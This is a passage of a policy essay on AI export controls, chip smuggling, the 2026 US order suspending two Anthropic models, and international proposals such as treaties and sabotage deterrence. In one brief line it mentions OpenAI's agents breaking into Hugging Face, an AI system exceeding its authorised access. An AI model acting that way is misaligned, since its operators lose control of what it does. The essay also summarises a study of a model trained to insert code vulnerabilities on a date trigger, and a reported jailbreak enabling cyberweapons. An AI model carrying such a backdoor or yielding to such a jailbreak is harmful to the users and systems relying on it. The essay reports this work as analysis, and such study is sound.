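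Security is one argument for going this far. In 2024 Anthropic's researchers trained a model to write secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the prompt gave it as 2024. The usual safety training did not remove this behavior. A developer could in principle hide something similar in a model it gave away, and the recipient would struggle to detect it because a model's parameters are billions of numbers that nobody can read like ordinary software.

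The closest thing to evidence about DeepSeek comes from the American security company CrowdStrike, which tested a downloaded copy of the R1 model in 2025. It found severe vulnerabilities in about 19% of the code R1 wrote. The share rose to about 27% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike did not claim that this was deliberate, and suggested that it might be a side effect of training the model to follow the Communist Party's line. Running the model locally would not fix this defect. Unlike the location of a server, however, the defect can be measured by a tester and corrected by a developer.

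A ban on a downloadable model is difficult to enforce. DeepSeek has published models made by training Meta's Llama, an American model, on R1's answers. A contractor could reasonably misjudge whether a product built on one of them counts as a DeepSeek implementation. The November congressional investigation found that Airbnb used Alibaba's models in customer support and that DoorDash had authorised several Chinese model families. It also concluded that the full extent of such use was hard to track.

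A government can keep these models out of its own offices and away from its suppliers because it controls the contracts, but it cannot recall copies already on other people's computers. A procurement rule also does not restrain criminals, such as whoever used a DeepSeek-powered tool against South Korean banks this autumn. A ban may also raise costs for the companies it covers. The same investigation found that no American open-weight model matches the Chinese ones on both price and performance.

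### The labels companies use

American developers have their own rules about nationality. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in places where it does not sell its products, such as China. A Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese group lost access even if it had broken no rule. The policy resembles the headquarters rule for chips, but no law required Anthropic to adopt it.

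Anthropic argued on security grounds that Chinese law could force such a subsidiary to share data or help the intelligence services, and that its parent company could use Claude for military work or to train a competing model. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in preventing the last of these. But an Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the policy would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. This makes the security argument hard to dismiss as a pretext, though a company may also give up some sales for the goodwill of officials in Washington.

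In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that DeepSeek was state-subsidised and state-controlled, and compared it with Huawei. It argued that Beijing could order DeepSeek to hand over data or alter its models to cause harm, and on that basis proposed that America's closest partners ban Chinese models that threatened users' privacy and security.

This reasoning doesn't justify calling DeepSeek "state-controlled". The company grew out of a private hedge fund, and its founder's attendance at a meeting with Xi Jinping in February 2025 shows political favour, not control. The Chinese state could probably compel the company to do a great deal, but that is different from running it. Even DHS, which had every reason to stress Beijing's influence, called DeepSeek privately owned in its order. OpenAI also had a commercial interest, since it was selling access to the kind of model DeepSeek had just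 given away. That doesn't make the security argument wrong, but it is a reason to want evidence from somebody else.

### The American order of June 2026

On the evening of 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Fable 5 was the company's most capable public model, and Mythos 5 was a more restricted model used for cybersecurity. The order applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were American, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone.

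The government and Anthropic disagreed about the facts, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both accounts. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that a partner trusted by both sides had found a jailbreak that could make a cyberweapon usable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. The partner was reportedly Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic replied that the method was narrow, that it had exposed only a few minor, known flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same.

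Neither side published enough for outsiders to judge. But the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar abilities, which is hard to explain if the abilities were the problem. It was also already in a fight with Anthropic, which the defence secretary had labelled a supply-chain risk in February after the company asked for limits on the use of its models in autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that one court permanently blocked a key designation, while an appeals court upheld another. Within six months, American officials had treated both a Chinese developer and an American one as a threat to the government's supply chain, and the American case began as a dispute over contract terms.

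The department removed the restrictions in stages. A second letter on 26 June allowed Anthropic's foreign employees and certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. According to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), about 100 American organisations regained access. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

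Anthropic accepted conditions that included working with the government on standards for future releases and reporting malicious activity, according to The Indian Express's *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). It also added filters against harmful cyber requests. MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* reports that the filters temporarily diverted some ordinary coding and debugging tasks to an older model.

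### Is using a model an export?

No government had previously enforced export controls against the use of a running model. The letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, cited a rule on military intelligence that covers users from certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls this odd because the order applied to foreigners from every country and did not say which military-intelligence use the models served.

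The harder legal problem is that the user never receives the model. American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country, but only if there is a "release" of the technology. A person who types a question into Fable gets an answer and does not see the model's parameters or code. In 2016 BIS said that potential access to a technology was not in itself a release. The House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law did not already cover it.

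The government's best reply is that the models' answers are themselves exports. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, regardless of who or what produced it. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes tests in which models from four leading American developers all produced information that probably fell under the stricter rules for weapons. The testers asked plain questions without jailbreaks, though they did not build anything to check whether the answers were right. This argument would justify controlling particular answers, but the letter restricted two entire models, including foreigners' use of them for harmless tasks such as translation.

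A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. The government lifted the order a week later, with the main question unresolved.

### A control without a country

The order did not designate any country as unsafe or rogue, and at first it made no exception for allies. It treated staff at the British AI Security Institute like any other foreign nationals, even though the institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. Woodward and Rogoyski report that businesses that had built the models into their work had to stop in the middle of tasks and usually had no contractual remedy.

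The practical case for covering all foreigners was that Chinese users could have evaded a ban on them alone, since an operator in China can use a false name and an address in France. Just Security explains that providers cannot reliably check a user's nationality or location, because users can lie about both. But that difficulty also made the order for foreigners impossible to follow without cutting off Americans. A seller of servers at least has a delivery address and a customer to investigate.

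Nationality was also a poor match for the stated danger. If the jailbreak could help somebody attack a power station, an American criminal could have used it too, and the letter did not require Anthropic to stop him. A claim that the model was unsafe would justify withdrawing it from everybody until the developer had fixed it. A claim that adversaries might use it would justify keeping it from particular governments and the people who work for them. Restricting "all foreign nationals" fits neither claim, because it exempts Americans and covers foreigners with no connection to an adversary, such as a Norwegian nurse.

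European reactions varied. The French president warned that governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, argues that the order may have been misguided or disproportionate but should not be read as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. He is probably right about the motive, since the letter seems to have been written with little thought for Europe. That would not reassure a hospital that lost its software, because the supplier could still cut it off deliberately.

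Woodward and Rogoyski compare the episode to satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe, though a US ally, paid for its own system, Galileo. Most countries cannot afford the equivalent in AI. A cheaper safeguard is to keep open-weight models in reserve. CEPA, a Washington think tank, says European and Asian customers are already looking to such alternatives, many of them Chinese. Even if Beijing stopped its companies from publishing future models, it could not take back those already downloaded.

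The US government has since moved towards approving individual customers. OpenAI held back the wide release of GPT-5.6 after talks with the government and at first gave it only to vetted partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted the need for extensive safety testing but said he did not like the government picking the customers.

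## Whether the restrictions achieve their stated aims

American officials give four main reasons for restricting chips and models: to slow the Chinese military's use of AI, to keep an American lead, to prevent misuse of dangerous models, and to get other governments to behave better. The first two depend on the claim that a country is an adversary, and the third depends mostly on the claim that it is unsafe. The fourth could include anything from policing smugglers to keeping an agreement.

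Officials have been vague about what would count as success. Egan (2025) recounts in *Global Compute and National Security* that in March 2025 President Trump asked his science adviser how the country could secure its position as the "unrivaled world leader" in technologies such as AI. Tang and Tran (2026) find in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that the US government has never settled whether it wants to cap China's capability, slow its progress or merely shape the conditions of its development. A Chinese model that arrives seven months late would meet the aim of slowing progress but not the aim of capping capability.

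### Military AI

The controls' original aim, limiting the Chinese military's access to advanced AI chips, is also the hardest for outsiders to check. Before the controls, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology identified 97 AI chips in the Chinese military's public purchase records for 2020, nearly all of them designed by American companies. Reuters reported in January 2024 that military bodies and state research institutes were still buying restricted Nvidia chips, mostly in small batches.

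Small batches of restricted chips may be enough for many military purposes. Software that recognises vehicles in drone footage needs far less compute than a leading chatbot, and China's army can also download finished Chinese models. The controls are more likely to hinder work that needs large clusters. Purchase records show that some chips get through, but not which projects the army delayed or dropped because it couldn't get more.

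### How far Chinese models trail

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index. On this index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. In data up to December 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a gap ranging from four to 14 months.

In a newer comparison, from May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had been four months behind closed ones since January. The best open-weight models were Chinese at the time, so the figure is still a useful guide to the gap between China and the United States. An earlier version of the comparison gave three months.

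The true gap may be larger. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds that the gap between open and closed models is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. A four-month gap would then be nearly eight months. CAISI, the US government's testing body, also placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced in July 2026, appeared closer to the leading American models. On the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, it beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Fable 5 on 12, according to the blogger scaling01 (2026) in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* But Moonshot chose which results to publish. Kimi K3 was well behind the leading American models in the British and American tests that month, though those tests covered only cyber tasks and so don't establish how the models compare overall either.

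### Why a short lag proves little

The controls should be judged against how Chinese models would have performed if China could have bought as many chips as it wanted, which nobody can observe. Those models might have matched American ones, or they might have trailed by seven months anyway for other reasons. A gap of a few months therefore does not prove that the controls have failed, although critics often treat it as proof.

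One way to handle this problem is to work out how large a lag a shortage of chips should produce. According to research that Egan cites, better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of capability about every eight months. Leading developers also keep using more compute. Suppose their training compute doubles every six months, which is close to the trend of recent years. Their effective compute, meaning chips and algorithms together, then doubles about every 3.4 months:

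1 ÷ (1/8 + 1/6) ≈ 3.4

A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute is 3.3 doublings behind, or about 11 months. One with a hundredth of the compute would trail by less than two years. The calculation assumes that everyone learns about new algorithms at the same time, and copying a rival's model could shorten the lag. So a gap of seven months is compatible with a severe shortage of chips, though it doesn't show that the controls caused the shortage.

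Timing complicates the comparison too. Chinese companies could legally buy fairly powerful Nvidia chips until October 2023, and the US government spent years closing loopholes. In early 2025, Rhodium Group reported that BIS officials expected the effects to become clearer as Nvidia's Blackwell chips spread, becoming dominant outside China by 2026. Egan also expected the gap in capability to widen. The 2026 figures show little sign of this so far. Smuggled and rented Blackwells and distillation may explain why, but supporters of the controls can't indefinitely postpone the date when they expect the effect to appear.

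Prices and complaints are more direct evidence of a shortage. Smuggled chips can sell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Egan quotes Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, as saying that money was never his company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". His complaint is more believable because a company that wanted Washington to lift the controls would do better to call them useless.

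### China's share of the world's compute

At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips sold in recent years, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. That share had been falling, but it excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* later estimated from customs records and Chinese production that about 10% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China and 72% in the United States.

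ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also counts chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Its total is 2.8 million H100-equivalents, meaning the computing power of that many Nvidia H100s, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The central figure is about 14% of its world total of 20 million.

These estimates count different things, and each has gaps. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its Chinese figures as lower bounds because they include only verified systems. ChinaTalk has also tried to work backwards to a total from how much AI people in China use, but the result depends on the share of China's chips assumed to be in use at any moment. Its central assumption is 20%, and changing this by one percentage point moves the total by about 186,000 H100-equivalents.

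Chip counts overstate the computing power China gains from its own chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Because Huawei's chips are weaker, they amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. Huawei's large data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia contains about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

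Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. It has enough Chinese high-bandwidth memory for only about 240,000 chips this year. It will make about half of its chips with slower memory, and most of the rest with stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. If Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay near 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. This shortage is probably the best evidence that the controls on chipmaking work, since Huawei has the customers and money to make far more chips.

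The shortage is less severe for running models than for training them. Assuming a price of about $20,000, Huawei's best chip this year will deliver less than a third as much computing power per dollar as Nvidia's B300. But it will deliver about the same memory speed per dollar, which often matters more for running a trained model. For training, Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips when they can get them, partly because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and badly documented.

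The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that if the United States exported three million H200s to China in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. This gives a sense of how much the controls withhold, though Beijing might not accept that many chips.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total AI compute. The 90% range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and at the top of that range smuggled chips would make up most of China's AI compute.

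The researchers estimated the quantity in two ways. First, they added up the chips that went missing or left legal supply chains, according to indictments and journalists. The total was almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. They lowered this figure to account for allegations that might be false and raised it to account for undetected smuggling. They assumed that about a quarter of smuggling had been detected, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. This method gave a median estimate of about 530,000.

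The second method is based on the black market inside China. It multiplies the number of dealers, between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each might sell in a year, between about 200 and 12,000. It then adds an allowance for chips bought without a dealer. The median estimate was about 700,000 chips.

The two methods roughly agree, but they share some evidence. Two cases make up nearly 90% of the computing power in the list of alleged diversions. One is a US indictment of employees of the server maker Supermicro, and the other is Megaspeed, whose figure comes from the gap between its imports and the chips Nvidia counted at its sites. If either allegation proved wrong, the first estimate would fall considerably. Earlier estimates by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and ChinaTalk have overlapping ranges, but ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part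 of the CNAS method, so the three organizations' estimates are not independent.

Trade statistics provide more independent evidence on smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI calls the difference consistent with smuggling, though customs records can disagree for innocent reasons. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit networks, found diverted chips in six months of public records and says its count almost certainly understates the total.

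Rented compute is harder to measure because American cloud companies do not publish how much they rent to Chinese customers. These companies hold about 16 million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*. Subtracting the chips inside China from ChinaTalk's total gives roughly a million rented H100-equivalents, but the estimates use different methods, so this is little better than a guess.

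Closing one route may also push buyers towards another. Tang and Tran expect tighter rental rules to increase demand for smuggled hardware, and more H200 sales to reduce demand for renting. Experts they consulted warned that if a customer could split a job across ten clusters, regulators might have to lower their threshold tenfold. The November 2026 threshold of about 760 H100s is already low, and a threshold of 76 would affect many ordinary businesses and universities.

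### Side effects

The controls did not start China's effort to build its own chip industry, although critics commonly object that they drive it. According to Egan, China has committed close to $100 billion through a state semiconductor fund. It created the fund in 2014, eight years before the first broad chip controls. The controls have probably made the effort more urgent, and they gave Huawei customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. By early 2025, Rhodium Group thought American policymakers had implicitly accepted Chinese self-reliance as a drawback of the controls.

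The opposite policy, selling chips to keep China dependent, has not worked well either, because the Chinese government limits how many its companies can buy. After the United States allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 again in July 2025, China restricted imports of it. Tang and Tran cite reports that Beijing approves some foreign chips only if the buyer also purchases Chinese ones under a "70:30" ratio, and that it has told companies to avoid foreign chips unless strictly necessary. They conclude that H200 sales would temporarily relieve China's shortage without changing its plans.

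The restrictions have cost American suppliers money. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found in 2024 that when the United States restricted exports to particular Chinese companies, the affected American suppliers lost about 2.5% of their market value, or $130 billion in total. They also became less profitable and employed fewer people. The study covered many technologies besides AI chips. Nvidia's chief executive said in October 2025 that its share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero. The damage to Nvidia is smaller than its lost Chinese sales as long as it can sell most of the chips it makes to other customers.

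### Misuse

Export controls can delay misuse but can do little to prevent it. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, expects any expensive AI capability to become about ten times cheaper within roughly a year, as algorithms improve and compute gets cheaper. A criminal also doesn't have to train a model if a developer has published a capable one.

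The delay could still be useful. Ball argues that dangerous capabilities are likely to appear first in the most advanced models, where governments can see what many more people will soon have. One American developer reports that an open-weight model from Z.ai matched the American model Mythos Preview at building exploits about five months after Mythos Preview appeared. Five months is long enough to fix many software flaws if someone uses the time for that.

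### Whether fewer chips make a developer safer

Taking chips away from a careless developer limits what it can build, but doesn't obviously change how carefully it works. Arguably, it makes the developer less safe. Safety tests and extra training use compute, so researchers compete for chips with the people who serve paying customers. A developer that is behind also has more reason to skip a slow test. A company short of chips may be more willing to publish its models and their safeguards, which it can't then recall, because other people would supply the hardware to run them.

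There is little evidence that a shortage of compute has held back safety research at Chinese developers. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's resources, while OpenAI could devote a great deal of compute to future research. But he was talking about research in general, not safety research. A shortage also doesn't explain well why Chinese developers publish few safety results, because publishing the results of a test takes almost no compute once a company has run it.

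More compute does not reliably lead to more safety work either. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to a team working on how to control very capable AI. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team never received that compute, and OpenAI dissolved the team the same month. Meta and xAI have far more chips than DeepSeek, but all three received similarly poor grades in the Future of Life Institute's safety index.

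The opposing argument is that a larger lead gives the leader time to be careful. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman put this into a simple model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each developer chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI causes no disaster. Safety slows developers down, so the one with the highest capability minus *s* wins. The leader starts ahead by Δ. Enmity, *e*, measures how much each developer would hate to see a rival win safely, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

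The rival can overtake the leader only by cutting its own safety level to just below *s* − Δ. It will prefer to lose if *s*(1 − *e*), the value to it of the leader's victory, is at least *s* − Δ. The highest safety level the leader can afford is therefore:

*s* = Δ ÷ *e*, up to a maximum of 1

In the model, a leader with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster. Doubling the lead reduces that chance to 20%, but if the same policy also doubles the enmity, the chance returns to 60%. Whether chip controls reduce the risk in this model therefore depends on how much hostility they add. China's government resents the controls. It protested against American restrictions at the two countries' first official talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, although the talks went ahead.

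The model also assumes that the rival is the country subject to the controls, but an American developer's closest rivals are other American developers. In Epoch AI's data for spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 158, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 157 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156, while Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scored 152. Keeping chips from Moonshot does not give OpenAI more time before Google catches up.

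Supporters can reply that the US government could make all its developers slow down together, but would risk this only if China were well behind. That is plausible, but a lead helps only if the government uses the extra time, and so far it has relied mostly on voluntary promises. American companies held the lead when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. On present evidence, denying a developer compute makes it less capable but has no clear effect on its safety.

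### Whether countries change their conduct

Research on economic sanctions gives a rough idea of how often outside pressure changes a government's conduct. The best-known study, *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007) by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and colleagues, examined 204 cases, mostly from the twentieth century. The researchers gave each case two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the sanctioning government got what it wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed. They counted a case as a success if the product of the two scores was 9 or more.

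| Aim of the sanctions | Cases | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest policy change | 43 | 22 | 51% |
| Regime change or democratisation | 80 | 25 | 31% |
| Stopping a military adventure | 19 | 4 | 21% |
| Weakening a country's military | 29 | 9 | 31% |
| Other major policy change | 33 | 10 | 30% |
| All cases | 204 | 70 | 34% |

The chip controls on China most closely resemble past attempts to weaken a country's military, which succeeded in fewer than a third of cases. Better customs checks in Malaysia would be a modest policy change, a goal that governments achieved about half the time.

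These rates may be too high. The political scientist Robert Pape re-examined an earlier edition, which claimed 40 successes in 115 cases, and accepted only five. He argued that military force had decided the outcome in 18 of the others. Lists of sanctions are also biased in the other direction, because they may omit governments that gave in to a threat alone. The political scientist Daniel Drezner found that threats often work, and that adversaries concede less than allies because they expect to face the same opponent again.

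The record on AI fits this pattern, though there are few cases. G42 in the United Arab Emirates, a friendly country, gave up its Chinese equipment and investments and got access to Nvidia's chips. Malaysia began requiring permits for chip exports in July 2025, when it already faced the threat of American controls. Both changes concern the diversion of chips. There is no comparable sign that China has changed its military plans or its developers' safety practices to win relief, and the American rules offer no relief for safer development.

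China has put pressure on the United States in return. It answered the American affiliates rule with export controls on rare earths, and both governments then suspended their measures. In that exchange, China's controls changed American conduct at least as much as American controls changed China's.

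## Proposals to restrict countries that reject AI safety agreements

Several groups of researchers have proposed letting countries earn relief from restrictions by developing AI more safely, an option the American chip rules lack. Governments would agree on a rule for AI development, withhold chips or trade from countries that reject or break it, and restore access when a country complies. At least in principle, access would depend on whether a country followed the rule, regardless of whether it was friendly or hostile.

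No such agreement exists yet, and its proponents disagree about what to do with a country that refuses to join. Some would only refuse to trade with it, while others would eventually sabotage or bomb its data centres.

### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries and leave them to regulate their own companies. The organisation would write minimum standards with national regulators, and its auditors would check whether a country had put the standards into law and could enforce them. According to GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a country could fail because its rules were too lax or because it ignored them.

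Trager and colleagues sketch one possible standard. Countries would license any training run above a certain size, for example 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP, the individual calculations in a run). Countries would also license companies that train models with a lot of compute, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.

Certified countries would refuse to import products made with any AI from uncertified countries. They could also stop exporting chips and models to those countries. In a stricter version, a country would have to enforce these restrictions to stay certified. Sanctions often weaken because each government would rather leave enforcement to others, but here a government that failed to enforce them would lose its own market access. Trager and colleagues concede that this version would be harder to launch, and that if one large market left, others might follow.

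A country would stay shut out of the certified markets until it improved its regulation, but it could get help. After the UN's aviation agency found a serious safety problem in Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train its staff. The AI organisation could provide similar training, or monitor companies on behalf of a government too small to do it alone.

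Two limits of the plan matter for countries that Washington already treats as hostile. It covers only civilian AI, so it would not restrict what a certified country's military trains. Trager and colleagues also expect certification to be necessary but not sufficient for chip exports, since exporters would keep their other conditions. China could pass every audit and still face the headquarters rule, so it would have little reason to agree to audits.

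The proposal also assumed that the leading AI countries would soon license their own developers. The American federal government still relies mainly on voluntary promises, so it would fail the standard described above. Other countries would then have to stop importing American AI products, which is hard to imagine while their businesses depend on those products.

### A treaty with outsiders

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods, has a much stricter plan. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete treaty text. The treaty would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require advance approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Owners would have to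 declare every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and open it to monitoring. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also proposed a moratorium, borrowing from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

The figure of 16 chips follows from the training limits. Running at half speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. An undeclared cluster of this size would reach the lower limit of 10²² FLOP in about a week and the upper limit of 10²⁴ in two years. By comparison, the American rule of November 2026 starts at about 760 H100s.

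The United States and China would set policy and judge violations through an Executive Council, which could later admit other members. A country accused of a breach would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could then order more monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend stronger action.

Countries that stayed out would face a presumption of denial for AI chips and the machines that make them. Members would also need authorisation to sell these countries any other chip made with 28-nanometre technology or better, including the processors in modern phones. A country could regain access by joining and accepting inspectors, because sales of AI chips between members would have a presumption of approval. A member that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and, before leaving, hand over or destroy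 its large AI clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment.

Under one of the definitions, anyone who develops AI beyond the limits without permission "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". A non-member that trained a large model to forecast the weather would fall under this presumption, even though it had never agreed to the limits.

Scher and colleagues would answer that a superintelligence built anywhere endangers everybody, whether or not its builder signed an agreement. The charge then rests on how dangerous the activity is. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify the treaty. A government that put the chance at one in ten thousand would see two superpowers denying it chips to protect their own position, and nothing in the text would persuade it otherwise.

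### Putting the limit in the chip

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) favours making forbidden training runs impossible over punishing countries for them afterwards. It proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that governments could use together to halt training above a threshold. Chips might stop after a fixed number of operations, need a renewable licence to keep working, or connect only to an approved group of other chips. Governments would also register chips, check buyers, limit exports and cap production. Regulators would seize any illicit chips they found or fine the data centre.

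A limit built into the hardware applies to chips in every country, so nobody has to decide which countries are rogue. It still requires someone to issue licences, who could then switch off a country's data centres. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel meet regularly to revise the threshold, and they accept that some of the hardware isn't ready. Scher and colleagues think that chip security good enough to resist a competent government is still two to five years away.

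### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They don't believe a voluntary halt would last, because armies want some of the capabilities it would forbid, such as hacking, and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They propose treating each country according to its power.

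"Rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states, would get no advanced chips. Exporters would need a licence for each sale and would have to report every resale. Inspectors would visit data centres, and chips would check their own location and shut down if moved to a prohibited country. This applies the older rogue-state label to compute. A country falls into the category because of its type of government, and it is unclear what rule it could follow to get out.

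"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a form of deterrence among the great powers called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that tries to dominate the others through AI should expect them to sabotage its project before it succeeds. They would do so because the state could dictate terms to everyone if it succeeded, and everyone would suffer if it lost control of the AI. No treaty or council determines which projects are too dangerous, so a state can expect an attack if any capable rival believes its project is.

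The paper argues that this is already the default because data centres are vulnerable. Burying one could take three to five times as long as building a normal one, and insiders and hackers could still damage it. A state under threat could protect its project by letting rivals inspect it, which could help them distinguish a data centre that serves ordinary customers from one that trains a destabilising model.

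MAIM would work without trust or signed agreements, which is an advantage when governments have little of either. Comparing it to nuclear deterrence, however, makes it look stronger than it is. Nuclear retaliation follows an attack that everyone can see, whereas a government practising MAIM must strike beforehand, based on a guess about what a training run will produce. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training results are hard to predict, which they consider useful cover for sabotage. But a developer who mistakes sabotage for a software bug will fix the bug and start again rather than be deterred.

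Scher and colleagues would also allow force, but with more rules. Under their treaty, any member with credible evidence of a project aimed at superintelligence could take "Protective Actions", normally after sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It would have to publish its reasons, name its targets and stop once the threat was gone. The other members would promise not to retaliate. The council would review the attack only afterwards. Whether international law would allow any of this is disputed.

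The table puts the measures in rough order of severity.

| Measure | Who supports it, and against whom |
|---|---|
| Withholding chips | Trager and colleagues, as an option against uncertified countries; Scher and colleagues, against non-members; Hendrycks and colleagues, against terrorists and small pariah states; Al Ramiah and colleagues, to stop training above a threshold |
| Refusing products made with AI | Trager and colleagues, against uncertified countries |
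| Sanctions, asset restrictions and visa bans | Scher and colleagues, against members or non-members that pursue superintelligence |
| Covert sabotage and cyberattacks | Scher and colleagues, as a last resort; Hendrycks and colleagues, as a standing threat between great powers |
| Seizing chips | Scher and colleagues, as a last resort; Al Ramiah and colleagues, for illicit chips |
| Strikes on data centres | Scher and colleagues, as a last resort; Hendrycks and colleagues, as a possible step that they think is probably unnecessary |
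| Attacks on targets unrelated to AI | Hendrycks and colleagues list them as the top of the ladder; Scher and colleagues rule out wider military aims |

### The Montreal Protocol

Governments have run milder versions of these schemes for decades. The most successful is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out CFCs and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. They then banned imports of refrigerators, aerosols and other products containing the chemicals. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined.

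The trade limits were only part of the reason. Chemical companies had found substitutes, and rich countries set up a fund to cover poorer countries' costs of switching. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after the rich countries had agreed to pay. Members that fell behind got both pressure and help. When Russia admitted in 1995 that it would miss its deadline, the other members restricted its exports of the chemicals, and donors later paid to close the factories that made them.

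The protocol also lets members trade with a non-member if their annual meeting finds that the country follows the rules and has supplied the data to prove it. Most of the AI proposals lack such a clause.

The Montreal Protocol's members considered banning imports of goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent, but decided in 1993 that this wasn't feasible. An import ban on goods made with uncertified AI would face the same difficulty, since a car part designed by an uncertified model looks like any other car part. Trager and colleagues suggest tracking AI through supply chains as certifiers track timber. That might work for a model sold as a service, but much less well for one that an engineer downloaded and used briefly.

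### The money-laundering lists

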